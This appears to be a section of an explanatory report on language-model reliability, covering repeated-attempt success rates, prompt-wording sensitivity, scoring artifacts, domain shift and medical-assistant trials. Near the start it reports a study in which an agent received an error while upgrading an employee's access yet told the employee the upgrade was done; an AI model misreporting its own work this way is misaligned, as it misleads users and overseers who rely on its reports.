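| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 % | 476 | 68 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same success rate per attempt, but Claude has nearly twice as many tasks that it solves on every attempt. GPT-5.4 solves more tasks at least once, but on 334 of them it also sometimes fails. The gap is even larger between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A company that looked only at the success rate per attempt would see little reason to prefer either model in each pair.

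These figures do not strictly measure repeatability, because another language model played the customer and its replies after the fixed opening request varied from run to run. The simulated customer also made mistakes. An automatic audit flagged 6.3 percent of its follow-up messages as unsupported or contradictory, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked.

Retrying helps less than the third column suggests, because someone has to notice the failure first. Li and colleagues examined about 80,000 failed attempts and found that in 81 percent, the agent had changed a record and then ended the conversation normally. In one case, an agent tried to upgrade an employee's access, received an error message, and told the employee that it had upgraded the access.

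### When attempts are not independent

The figure of 43 percent assumes that every attempt has the same 90 percent chance of success, whatever happened in the others. This is rarely true when the 90 percent is an average over different tasks. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded in 61 percent of attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on about 2 percent of them. The measured figure was about 25 percent, because some tasks were easy for the model and others very hard. In the extreme case, an agent that always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth has both an average and a pass^8 of 90 percent.

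Attempts at the same task can also affect one another or fail for a shared reason. An outage in the booking database will make several attempts in a row fail. If an agent issues a refund and then fails, the account is changed for the next attempt, and the agent may issue a second refund. Li and colleagues prevented this by restoring the original records before every attempt, but a real company usually can't. Multiplying the success rates may therefore give a figure that is too low or too high, so it is safest to measure runs of the required length directly.

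### The same error every time

A language model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. *When Stability Fails* (2026) tested three language models on selecting the genes that met a threshold of statistical significance. The models usually returned the same list each time, but some of these lists had no genes in common with the reference list from a standard statistics program. Agents can also fail consistently. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash failed every attempt at one group of 18 tasks. Its results varied more on another group of 48 tasks, where it solved 54 percent at least once in three attempts and 31 percent all three times.

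Some methods of reducing variation make such errors more regular. One is to ask the model several times and take the most common answer. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 70 percent of the time, the majority of five independent answers will be right 84 percent of the time. But if the model is right only 30 percent of the time, the majority will be right just 16 percent of the time. Setting the temperature to zero would normally make the model answer the first question correctly in every run and the second incorrectly in every run. A tester who saw only one answer to each question would not learn that the model gives the other answer 30 percent of the time when its answers are sampled.

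### What to state and what to engineer away

Engineers can remove the variation caused by rounding, and they can make random sampling repeatable too. A program computes its random choices from a starting number, called a *seed*, and the same seed produces the same choices again. Xin and colleagues generated 512 answers at a temperature of 1 on each of three models, then replayed them in different batches, and every answer matched exactly. Only the provider can guarantee such repeatability, and only for one model on one arrangement of hardware and software. According to *GYROval*, hosted services currently do not. The guarantee would be most useful to someone who has to reconstruct a particular answer, such as an auditor investigating a disputed bill. It would not make the answers better. In Xin and colleagues' tests, the repeatable mode of one server program was no more accurate than the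 standard server.

A stated failure rate is enough for most users. Glucose meter readings also vary, and Accu-Chek publishes how much they vary instead of promising identical results. If the company with the support chatbot runs each of its 119 sampled conversations once, the failure rate it finds already includes variation between runs, provided it tests with the settings and server loads that customers will encounter. A business that needs the same task to succeed every day also needs the success rate for that task, or pass^k with k set to the number of repetitions it depends on.

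Measuring a rate or fixing the seed does not correct an error that the model makes every time. A guarantee of identical output applies only to identical input, and customers with the same problem seldom describe it in the same words.

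## How much does the wording of a prompt change the answer?

Two customers who dispute the same duplicate charge will write different messages to the support chatbot, and one of them may get a worse answer. Wording is therefore an influence factor, as haematocrit is for a glucose meter. Researchers usually study its effect by altering benchmark prompts in one of four ways and comparing the results.

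| Change | Example | Does the task stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Format | "Question:" becomes "QUESTION-", or options A, B, C become 1, 2, 3 | yes |
| Paraphrase | "Why was I billed twice?" becomes "Can you explain these two identical charges?" | yes, if the paraphrase is faithful |
| Added content | the customer also describes an old complaint, or suggests a wrong explanation | not always |
| Several turns | the customer mentions the second charge only after the chatbot has replied | no, because the chatbot first has to respond to partial information |

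If a new format or a faithful paraphrase turns a right answer into a wrong one, the model is at fault. The other two changes are harder to judge. If the customer adds that the bank called the second charge a temporary hold, a human adviser might reasonably answer differently too. The survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) similarly separates prompt sensitivity, a large change in behaviour between equivalent wordings, from "specification fragility", a failure on requests that are vague or incomplete.

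### Early results and how to measure sensitivity

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied prompt formatting, such as spacing, capitals and separators. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) paraphrased instructions on a large scale and found that the ranking of models could change with the paraphrase. They called on researchers to test models with many prompts instead of one.

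Three measures are common in this work. The *spread* is a model's best accuracy minus its worst across a set of prompts. The *standard deviation* describes how far its accuracy typically lies from its average. Spearman's *rank correlation* compares the order of the models under two prompts. For K models, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (K(K² − 1))

where d is the number of places by which a model moves. A value of 1 means that the order is the same, and −1 means that it is reversed. The following accuracies are invented.

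| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 80 % | 76 % | 70 % |
| Wording 2 | 82 % | 77 % | 69 % |
| Wording 3 | 60 % | 75 % | 71 % |
| Average | 74 % | 76 % | 70 % |
| Spread | 22 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| Standard deviation | 9.9 points | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |

The models rank in the same order under wordings 1 and 2, so the rank correlation between those wordings is 1. Under wording 3, model A falls from first place to third and the other two each rise one place. The squared changes in rank add up to 6, which gives a correlation of −0.5 with either of the other wordings. The average over the three pairs of wordings is zero. A tester would recommend model A after using only wording 1 but rank it last after using only wording 3.

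The spread between a model's best and worst scores across prompts can only grow as a tester adds prompts, so a spread over four prompts is not comparable with one over twelve. Chance also inflates the spread when the test is short. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models questions from the American law school admission test with three sets of instructions. On 77 questions, a small Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 scored 53.2, 59.7 and 70.1 percent, a spread of 17 points. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, it scored 63.2, 61.7 and 62.7 percent, a spread of 1.5 points, so most of its apparent sensitivity on the shorter test was noise.

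### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

A large spread can also arise because the scoring program scores answers incorrectly. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each. They scored most of the benchmarks twice, first with traditional methods. For multiple-choice questions, the traditional program takes the most probable option as the model's choice and ignores the answer the model writes. For open questions, it extracts the answer by fixed rules or counts the words it shares with a reference answer. For the second scoring, they gave the full answers to another language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and asked it whether each meant the same as the correct answer.

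On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma-2 model scored between 25 percent, which is what guessing among four options would give, and 90 percent under the traditional method, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with that method and 0.5 with the model judge. The average rank correlation among the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge. For mathematics problems, where the rule-based program could recognise equivalent expressions, the two methods agreed and both showed little sensitivity to the template. A rule-based scorer can evidently work well if it accepts every correct form of the answer.

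Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found an extreme case of the same problem. They tested small open models on five versions of each prompt, one of which asked for reasoning before the answer. Their program scored only the first character of each reply, so a reply that began "Looking at the options" counted as wrong even if it went on to give the correct answer. The average accuracy of five models on ARC-Challenge fell from 79.6 to 14.2 percent. When they searched the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is", accuracy rose to 75.5 percent. When they instead made each model add a single letter at the end of its reasoning, accuracy was 80.8 percent.

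Large differences remained between the other four versions. When models had to classify text as positive or negative, the spread was 8.4 points for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and 50 points for Mistral-7B, which is nearly twice its size. Size did not reliably predict spread among the ten models compared, all of which had fewer than 8 billion weights. These figures may still contain scoring errors, because the repair covered only the version that asked for reasoning. The largest spread, 91.6 points, came from a small reasoning model, and such models tend to begin with something other than their answer. One of the four versions also included three solved examples, so it differed in more than wording.

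Comparing probabilities sometimes gives the more stable scores. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models on 52 tasks in ten formats. For the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, which Hua and colleagues also tested, the standard deviation across formats was about 1.5 points when the program compared probabilities and about 16 points when it required the written answer to match exactly. The two studies may have reached opposite results because Seleznyov and colleagues put two solved examples in the same format before each question, which showed the model what form of answer to give. A tester has to check the scoring program against the replies that each prompt produces.

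Some variation remains even with better scoring. With the model judge, the rank correlation among Hua and colleagues' four open models was only 0.74 on OpenbookQA, another set of science questions, and 0.50 on GPQA, a set of very hard ones. They report higher correlations for these benchmarks, 0.94 and 0.90, but those figures also include three commercial models.

Hua and colleagues also had human annotators mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. For 27 percent of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge hardly changed, but 14 percent of the ARC-Challenge questions in the human check had such mixed results. On GPQA, the figure was 48 percent. They conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness. This is true of the average score, because questions that become wrong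 offset others that become right, but for a person who asks one of the mixed questions once, the template can determine whether the answer is right.

### Are larger models less sensitive?

Seleznyov and colleagues also ran ten of their tasks on two much larger models. The average spread across formats was 3.2 points for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 4.5 points for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On some tasks, the spread for the larger models still reached 8 to 10 points. DeepSeek V3 was more accurate than GPT-4.1 but also more sensitive to format.

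*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial models with a wider range of changes. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from the original prompt to the worst variant of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, odd spacing, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
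| Spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Stray characters around the prompt affected the commercial models much less than the small Llama model, but damaged words made all three perform worse. Human experts and a language model checked samples of the altered questions and judged that 99.8 percent still contained all the information needed. Paraphrasing had little effect on two of the models, but this may be misleading because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that its standardised language could make a question easier. The same question written by a hurried customer might be harder.

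Changes to a prompt can also compound. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45 percent, far more than either change did alone. As with the glucose meter, a tester who varies one thing at a time will miss these combined effects, and text allows far more combinations than the conditions of a blood test do.

Romanou and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. They score each answer as 1 or 0 and split the total variance into two parts:

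total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Whether a model answers correctly can vary between questions, because some are consistently easy for it and others consistently hard, and within a question, because it gets the question right under some wordings and wrong under others. Wording accounted for about half of the total variance for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones.

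Wording can account for a large share of the variance even when it affects few questions. Suppose a model answers 99 questions out of 100 correctly with every wording and the last one with half of them. Its accuracy is 99.5 percent, and the total variance is 0.995 × 0.005, or 0.004975. The last question has a variance of 0.25, which contributes 0.0025 to the average over 100 questions, so wording accounts for about half the total variance. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so their figure for wording includes any variation that would occur if the same prompt were repeated. They treat it as an upper bound.

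Large reasoning models appear much less sensitive to prompt wording in Ku's results. On the 1,037 law school questions, GPT-5 scored 98.8 percent with a plain request, 98.6 percent when told to act as an expert and follow a set method, and 98.6 percent when told to reply with a single letter. Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9, 98.0 and 97.8 percent. Statistical tests showed that any true differences between the prompts were probably smaller than two percentage points. Shuffling the answer choices also made no meaningful difference.

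Ku changed the instructions and the order of the answer choices but not the wording of the questions, while Romanou and colleagues changed the questions themselves. GPT-5 could reason at length in Ku's test but ran with minimal reasoning in *Brittlebench*. Scores near 99 percent also leave little room for variation. Reasoning probably does not explain the whole difference, since Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from damaged wording only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. The problem also persists in newer models. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, including some released in 2026, and found that their ability to handle reworded instructions varied widely.

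### Extra content and longer conversations

Rigid scoring is less of a concern when the user has asked for a particular form, such as a text of at least 400 words. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, and used a language model to write nine variants of each. Three variants rephrased the prompt. Three added a compatible requirement that the program did not score, such as a blank line between paragraphs. The last three changed the requirement or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words".

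They measured how often a model succeeded on every prompt in a group. They call this *reliable@k*, where k is the number of prompts in the group, including the original. For GPT-5, the results were:

| Prompts that must all succeed | GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| The original alone | 95.9 % |
| The original and three rephrased versions | 90.4 % |
| The original and three with an altered requirement or task | 88.7 % |
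| The original and three with an added requirement | 86.5 % |
| All ten | 78.4 % |

GPT-5 had the best result of the 46 models tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, fell from 61.6 to 27.9 percent. If GPT-5's successes on the ten prompts were independent, each with a 95.9 percent chance, it would have scored only about 66 percent on the last row. Its actual score was higher because here too failures cluster in the harder groups. Some of the fall would probably also occur if the same prompt were sent ten times, and Dong and colleagues did not separate that effect from the effect of wording.

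The added requirements, though harmless, hurt performance more than rephrasing did. A model has to satisfy them along with everything else, which makes the task slightly harder. A test with harmless additions does not measure how well a model handles misleading ones. If a customer proposes a wrong explanation for a charge, for example, the chatbot has to weigh that claim against the account record.

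Splitting a request over several messages has a larger effect. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) divided complete benchmark instructions into pieces that together contained the same information, which a simulated user supplied over a conversation. Average performance was 90 percent when models received the whole instruction at the start and 65 percent when they received it in pieces. Performance fell for every model tested, from a small Llama to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest available. It fell even in two-turn conversations. After a model made a mistake, it usually failed to recover.

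The support chatbot's customers will often write this way, because they don't know in advance which details matter. A test of complete, single messages would miss the problem, so a specification should state whether its failure rate covers requests that develop over several turns. The result also suggests that when a conversation has gone wrong, it may help users to start a new one and put everything into the first message.

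### Are people just as sensitive?

A model's sensitivity to the wording of a prompt is less worrying if people are just as sensitive. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave human annotators and language models the same text classification tasks and made the same changes to the instructions for both. Both groups were sensitive to new sets of labels and new label formats. Typing errors and reversed label order affected the people less than the models.

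Comparing models with people helps to separate faults in the model from faults in the task. If people also change their answers when a researcher replaces "angry" with "annoyed", the two labels probably don't mean the same thing, and the model's change may be reasonable. A misspelt word rarely alters how people understand a question, so a change in the model's answer is harder to justify. The study concerns classification, where the right label is often a matter of judgement, so it doesn't show that people would answer a question about a bill differently because of an extra line break.

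### Training, voting and better prompts

An obvious remedy is to train a model on many wordings of each task. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared several ways of doing this on four models with up to 8 billion weights, training on 48 datasets and testing on 11 from other kinds of task. Most methods helped, but in every case a gap of 40 to 57 percent of performance remained between the best and worst prompts. The main score measures how much an answer overlaps with a reference text, so scoring may account for part of this gap too, though the methods ranked in mostly the same order on a separate measure of accuracy.

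The simplest methods did about as well as the elaborate ones. During training, the program adjusts the model's weights after each batch of examples to improve its answers. When Sadrieh and Štefánik put all the wordings of an example into the same batch, different wordings pushed 57 to 64 percent of the weights in opposite directions. Using one wording per batch avoided this conflict and worked better. On the smallest Llama model, it raised the score for the worst prompt from 0.21 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two specialised methods reward a model for treating equivalent prompts alike. They made the model do so during training, but the effect mostly disappeared on new tasks.

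A user who cannot retrain the model can ask the same question in several formats and take the most common answer. Seleznyov and colleagues found that this reduced the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 points for DeepSeek V3. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 points for both models, and each answer required several requests.

They also tested *batch calibration*, which corrects a model's habit of preferring certain answers. It averages the model's preference for each answer over many questions and subtracts that average. This reduced the spread for six of the eight open models, but the method assumes that the possible answers are about equally common. When 90 percent of the questions had the same answer, it lost more performance than any other method. The correction might therefore work on ordinary support messages but fail when a billing error sends thousands of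 customers to the chatbot with the same problem.

Users can also write more precise prompts. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) finds across 132,000 variants that prompts with high scores also produce more stable results. It attributes this to the field's technical terms and to explicit instructions. A program that rewrote prompts accordingly reduced variance in code generation by up to 40.7 percent. Part of the link between high scores and stability may be arithmetic, since scores close to the maximum cannot vary much.

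### What an average over prompts hides

Testing with many prompts makes comparisons between models fairer, because the result no longer depends on how well a single template happens to suit each model. The average accuracy across the prompts also estimates how often users will get a right answer, if the tester weights each wording by how often users write it.

But each user writes in a particular way, so the average may not describe the accuracy they get. Model A in the invented table has an average accuracy of 74 percent, which none of its three wordings produces. People who write in the style of the first two get about 81 percent, and people who write in the style of the third get 60. If people keep to the same style, these differences do not even out over time. Someone who always types in fragments, or who makes many spelling mistakes because they are not writing in their first language,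 may get the worse result every time. A company can detect this only if it reports failure rates separately for each writing style.

An average also doesn't show how errors are distributed across questions. Suppose two models each average 90 percent accuracy across ten wordings. One answers the same nine questions in ten correctly under every wording and always fails the tenth. The other answers each question correctly under nine of the ten wordings. Rephrasing a failed question would never help with the first model and would nearly always help with the second. To distinguish them, a tester needs to report how many questions have answers that change between right and wrong with the wording, as Hua and colleagues did in their human check.

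The company that runs the chatbot can treat format as an operating condition because it writes the system prompt and the template around each message, and can test one version and keep it fixed. It cannot fix how customers word their messages, so the failure rate in the specification has to account for that variation.

Customers can check an answer themselves by asking the same question in other words, preferably in a new conversation. If the question has only one right answer and the two replies contradict each other, at least one is wrong. The check requires no reference answer, but it misses any error the model makes under both wordings.

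## Does accuracy in one domain carry over to another?

The company with the support chatbot tested it on billing disputes. If the chatbot starts answering questions about mortgages, its failure rate may change even if customers write in the same style. A difference between the test cases and the cases in later use is called a *domain shift*, and it can take three forms.

- The inputs differ. Mortgage customers ask about things that never came up in the test, or customers write in another language.
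- The relation between the input and the right answer differs. The right answer to "What number do I call for an ambulance?" is 999 in Britain and 000 in Australia.
- The world has changed since the developer trained the model. The bank raises its late fee, and the model still quotes the old one.

When a model gives an outdated fee, the correct answer has changed but the model's answer has not, so the model has not drifted. A company can often fix the error by adding the missing fact to the prompt, such as the current fee or the customer's country.

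When only the frequencies of the tasks change, a tester can correct for the change by reweighting the results, as with GPT-4o and the two mixes of reading questions. Zhao notes that testers can also deliberately include failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use and reweight the results afterwards. But reweighting can't give a failure rate for mortgage questions if the test didn't include any.

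### A limit on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what a low error rate in one domain guarantees in another. They define a domain as a distribution of inputs together with a function that gives the right answer to each. Their theory covers classifiers that answer yes or no, such as a spam filter that one group of users trained and a new user takes over. Leaving aside an allowance for sampling error, the result is

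ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) is the error rate of classifier h in the old domain S (the "source"), and ε_T(h) is its error rate in the new domain T (the "target").

The distance d(S, T) depends on the whole class of classifiers to which h belongs. Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some share of the old inputs and some share of the new ones. The distance is twice the largest difference between these two shares over all pairs in the class.

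The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old-domain and new-domain error rates that any single classifier in the class can achieve.

The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. Wherever the two disagree, one of them is wrong, so in the old domain they disagree on at most a fraction ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the inputs. In the new domain, that fraction can be larger by at most ½ d(S, T). There, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is also wrong, and the second case adds at most ε_T(h*). These terms add up to the right-hand side of the formula.

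Suppose a spam filter misjudges 4 percent of the old users' mail. Among all pairs of possible filters, the pair whose rate of disagreement changes most disagrees on 5 percent of the old users' mail and 15 percent of the new users' mail, so half the distance is 10 percentage points. The best joint filter misjudges 1 percent of the old mail and 2 percent of the new, so λ is their sum, 3 percent. The original filter will therefore misjudge at most 4 + 10 + 3 = 17 percent of the new mail. It may do much better, because the bound allows for the worst case. If the disagreement had changed by 60 points instead of 10, the limit would be 67 percent, which is higher than the 50 percent error rate expected from tossing a coin.

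The distance measures how much the inputs differ between the two domains, and λ shows whether one rule can serve both. If people in Britain and Australia ask for the ambulance number in the same words, the distance is zero. But any fixed answer is wrong in at least one country, so λ is 100 percent and the bound gives no guarantee of accuracy.

### Why the bound is hard to use for a language model

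The theorem holds for every classifier in the class, whatever data its developer used. The old domain could therefore be a benchmark on which someone has already measured a model's error, but the other two terms are a problem.

A tester can estimate the distance without knowing any correct answers, by training another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The more accurately it separates them, the larger the distance. But a large neural network can easily tell medical questions from billing questions by their vocabulary. If the class of classifiers includes such networks, half the distance is close to 100 percent, even if the model answers both kinds of question equally well. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) adds that the distance may be hard to estimate in practice, because it is a maximum over all pairs of classifiers.

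The allowance for sampling error is also a problem, because it grows with the class's *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible the class is. For a class with a VC dimension of one billion, a tester would need on the order of 100 trillion sample inputs from each domain to bring the allowance below ten percentage points.

Estimating λ usually requires some correct answers from the new domain, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out. According to *UDALM* (2021), practitioners assume that λ is small and ignore it. A tester with enough correct answers from the new domain could measure the model's error there directly and would not need the bound.

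### Scores by subject

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know2Guess*, measured performance in five subjects directly. They gave nine open models 1,080 short questions. About a fifth of the questions have no answer that a model could know, such as who painted an invented mural, and the right response is to admit this. The score is the percentage of questions on which the model either answered correctly or rightly declined. These are the results for five of the models:

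| Model | Commonsense | Trivia | Medicine | Several-step questions | Science | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | 72.9 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.5 | 42.5 | 19.4 | 36.2 | 48.9 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 57.1 | 24.1 | 47.4 | 60.0 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.4 | 60.8 | 25.0 | 58.7 | 68.0 | 57.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 31.3 | 77.8 | 24.1 | 66.7 | 69.8 | 54.0 |

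A good score in one subject clearly doesn't guarantee a good score in another. FLAN-T5-XL, an old model, slightly outscored Qwen3.5 in commonsense and got almost nothing right in science. Mistral and Qwen3.5 are three points apart overall, but Mistral is 17 points ahead in trivia and 41 behind in commonsense. (The paper's text nevertheless lists commonsense among Mistral's best subjects, which contradicts its own table.)

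The largest gap for Qwen3.5 is between commonsense and medicine. Chance cannot explain it, because a score of 25 percent on the 216 medical questions has a margin of error of only about six points. But the medical questions may be faulty. They come from a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, yet the medical example that Meng and colleagues print asks what cannot be seen in the liver of a chronic alcoholic out of "all the following", without listing any options. Their commonsense example does include its options.

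Qwen3-8B declined every unanswerable question in the test. If these were spread evenly over the subjects, they account for about 43 of its 52 successes in medicine. It then answered only about nine of some 173 answerable medicine questions correctly, or 5 percent, when blind guessing among four options would give 25 percent. A score so far below chance suggests that something is wrong, so the medicine column is poor evidence about medical knowledge. All nine models are also small by current standards, and the two newer Qwen models ran with their reasoning switched off.

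### Rare tasks and improbable answers

Domains can also differ in how often a task appears in a model's training text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that a program trained to predict the next word of internet text would do better on common tasks and probable answers, even where probability should not matter. One test used a cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 places is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, correctly decoded a sentence as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the shift was 12.

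| GPT-4's task | What varied | Accuracy, common or probable | Accuracy, rare or improbable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list of words | the answer | 97 % | 53 % |
| Decode a cipher | the answer | 51 % | 13 % |
| Translate into Pig Latin | the version of the task | 42 % | 23 % |
| Encode a sentence in a cipher | the sentence to encode | 21 % | 11 % |

The effect of the answer's probability is hard to account for in a specification. The instructions are the same whether the answer is a common or an unusual sentence, and users don't know which it will be before they get the answer.

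A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of the tasks. When they made the tasks harder, for example by asking it to sort words that all began with the same letter, it again did better on the common version. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. It formed acronyms from the first letter of each word with 100 percent accuracy and from the second letter with 99.9 percent, but wrote far more reasoning for the second-letter version, which is rarer.

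Better instructions may help with rare tasks. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which generates written instructions for a task, reports its largest gains on the less common cipher shifts. This may be because the instructions include what to do when a letter moves past the end of the alphabet.

Newer models can still fail badly on rare tasks. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same 80 programming problems in several languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. In Befunge-98, the esoteric language in which the models did best, the highest score with any of five prompting methods was 11.2 percent, or nine problems. The paper attributes the drop to how rare these languages are in training data. Rarity is probably a large part of the cause, but a Befunge program is also laid out on a two-dimensional grid, which would slow down a skilled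 Python programmer too. *EsoLang-Bench* varies how rare the task is but not how probable the answer is, so it doesn't show whether the cipher effect persists in current models.

The result depends on the served system as well as the model. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested six agents on the same benchmark, *EsoLang-Bench*. Metaprogramming, or writing programs that write other programs, lets an agent work partly in a language it knows well. The agents' scores were much further apart on *EsoLang-Bench* than on a composite of mainstream coding benchmarks. A customer who compared them only on mainstream tasks would have seen little difference.

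### The same model in other people's hands

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) gave the unevenness of these systems a popular name. It reports an experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more tasks and worked 25.1 percent faster. On another task, which the researchers chose because it was outside the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The experiment shows that people can accept a model's errors, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work, because the researchers picked the task.

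People can also get poor results when they use a model for tasks it does well alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a description of a medical problem, such as a sudden severe headache, as though it were their own. They had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they considered relevant. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Doctors had agreed on the answers for all ten problems beforehand.

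| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9 % | 56.3 % |
| People using the models | under 34.5 % | under 44.2 % |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7 % | 57.3 % |

The control group was better than the model users at naming conditions and about as good at choosing an action. On their own, the models usually named a relevant condition but often recommended the wrong action, so accuracy did not fully carry over even between the two questions about the same patient.

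Bean and colleagues found that accuracy was lost both during the conversations and in the participants' final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of the conversations, compared with 91 to 99 percent when they had the full description. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants began with incomplete information, and only seven of them added more symptoms later. Participants then left many correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

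The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Another participant received the Australian emergency number.

The domain shift changed the inputs from complete case descriptions to whatever a worried person thought to type. It also meant that a good answer counted only if the person acted on it. Exam scores did not predict how well users did. Bean and colleagues selected 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80 percent while its users scored below 20. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did better than real people, and their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to real people's scores.

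The trial took place between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether their users will benefit. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap for conditions. A single match was enough, so a longer list had a better chance, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average.

Newer tests still find a gap between medical knowledge and its use in conversation. *Hx2Dx* (2026) found that seven models lost a substantial share of their accuracy when they had to question the patient and choose the investigations themselves. They recovered much of it when someone else asked the right questions. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians and models questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The physicians diagnosed 48 percent correctly and the models 27 percent.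 These experiments show that gathering information is a weakness of the models and not only of their users. Given Bean and colleagues' results, however, a model's score with simulated patients should not be taken as a forecast of its performance with real ones.

### Have the differences between domains narrowed?

Whether accuracy carries over depends partly on how one measures the difference between domains. Suppose an old model scores 90 percent in law and 70 percent in medicine, and its successor scores 98 and 94. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 4, but both models fail three times as often in medicine as in law. Gaps in points shrink automatically as scores approach 100 percent, which is why o1 seemed to do as well on rare tasks as on common ones until McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder.

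The three Qwen models in Meng and colleagues' table allow a rough comparison across generations. Their overall scores rise from 38 to 47 to 57 percent. The gap between their best and worst subjects widens from 29 to 36 to 47 points, but only when the doubtful medical questions are included. Without them, it stays about the same, at 13, 13 and 14 points. The models also differ in size, so these results may not come from the change of generation alone.

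*MTDiag* (2026) cites a review of 39 clinical benchmarks in which models scored up to 90 percent on knowledge questions but only about 45 percent on practical diagnosis. Part of that gap may exist because practical diagnosis is harder for everyone. To separate the models' weakness from the difficulty of the test, researchers need human results on the same cases, as in *MedRoundsQA*. To find out whether the weakness is shrinking, they would also have to test several generations of models on the same cases, which would have to be hard enough that the latest models still fail some of them.

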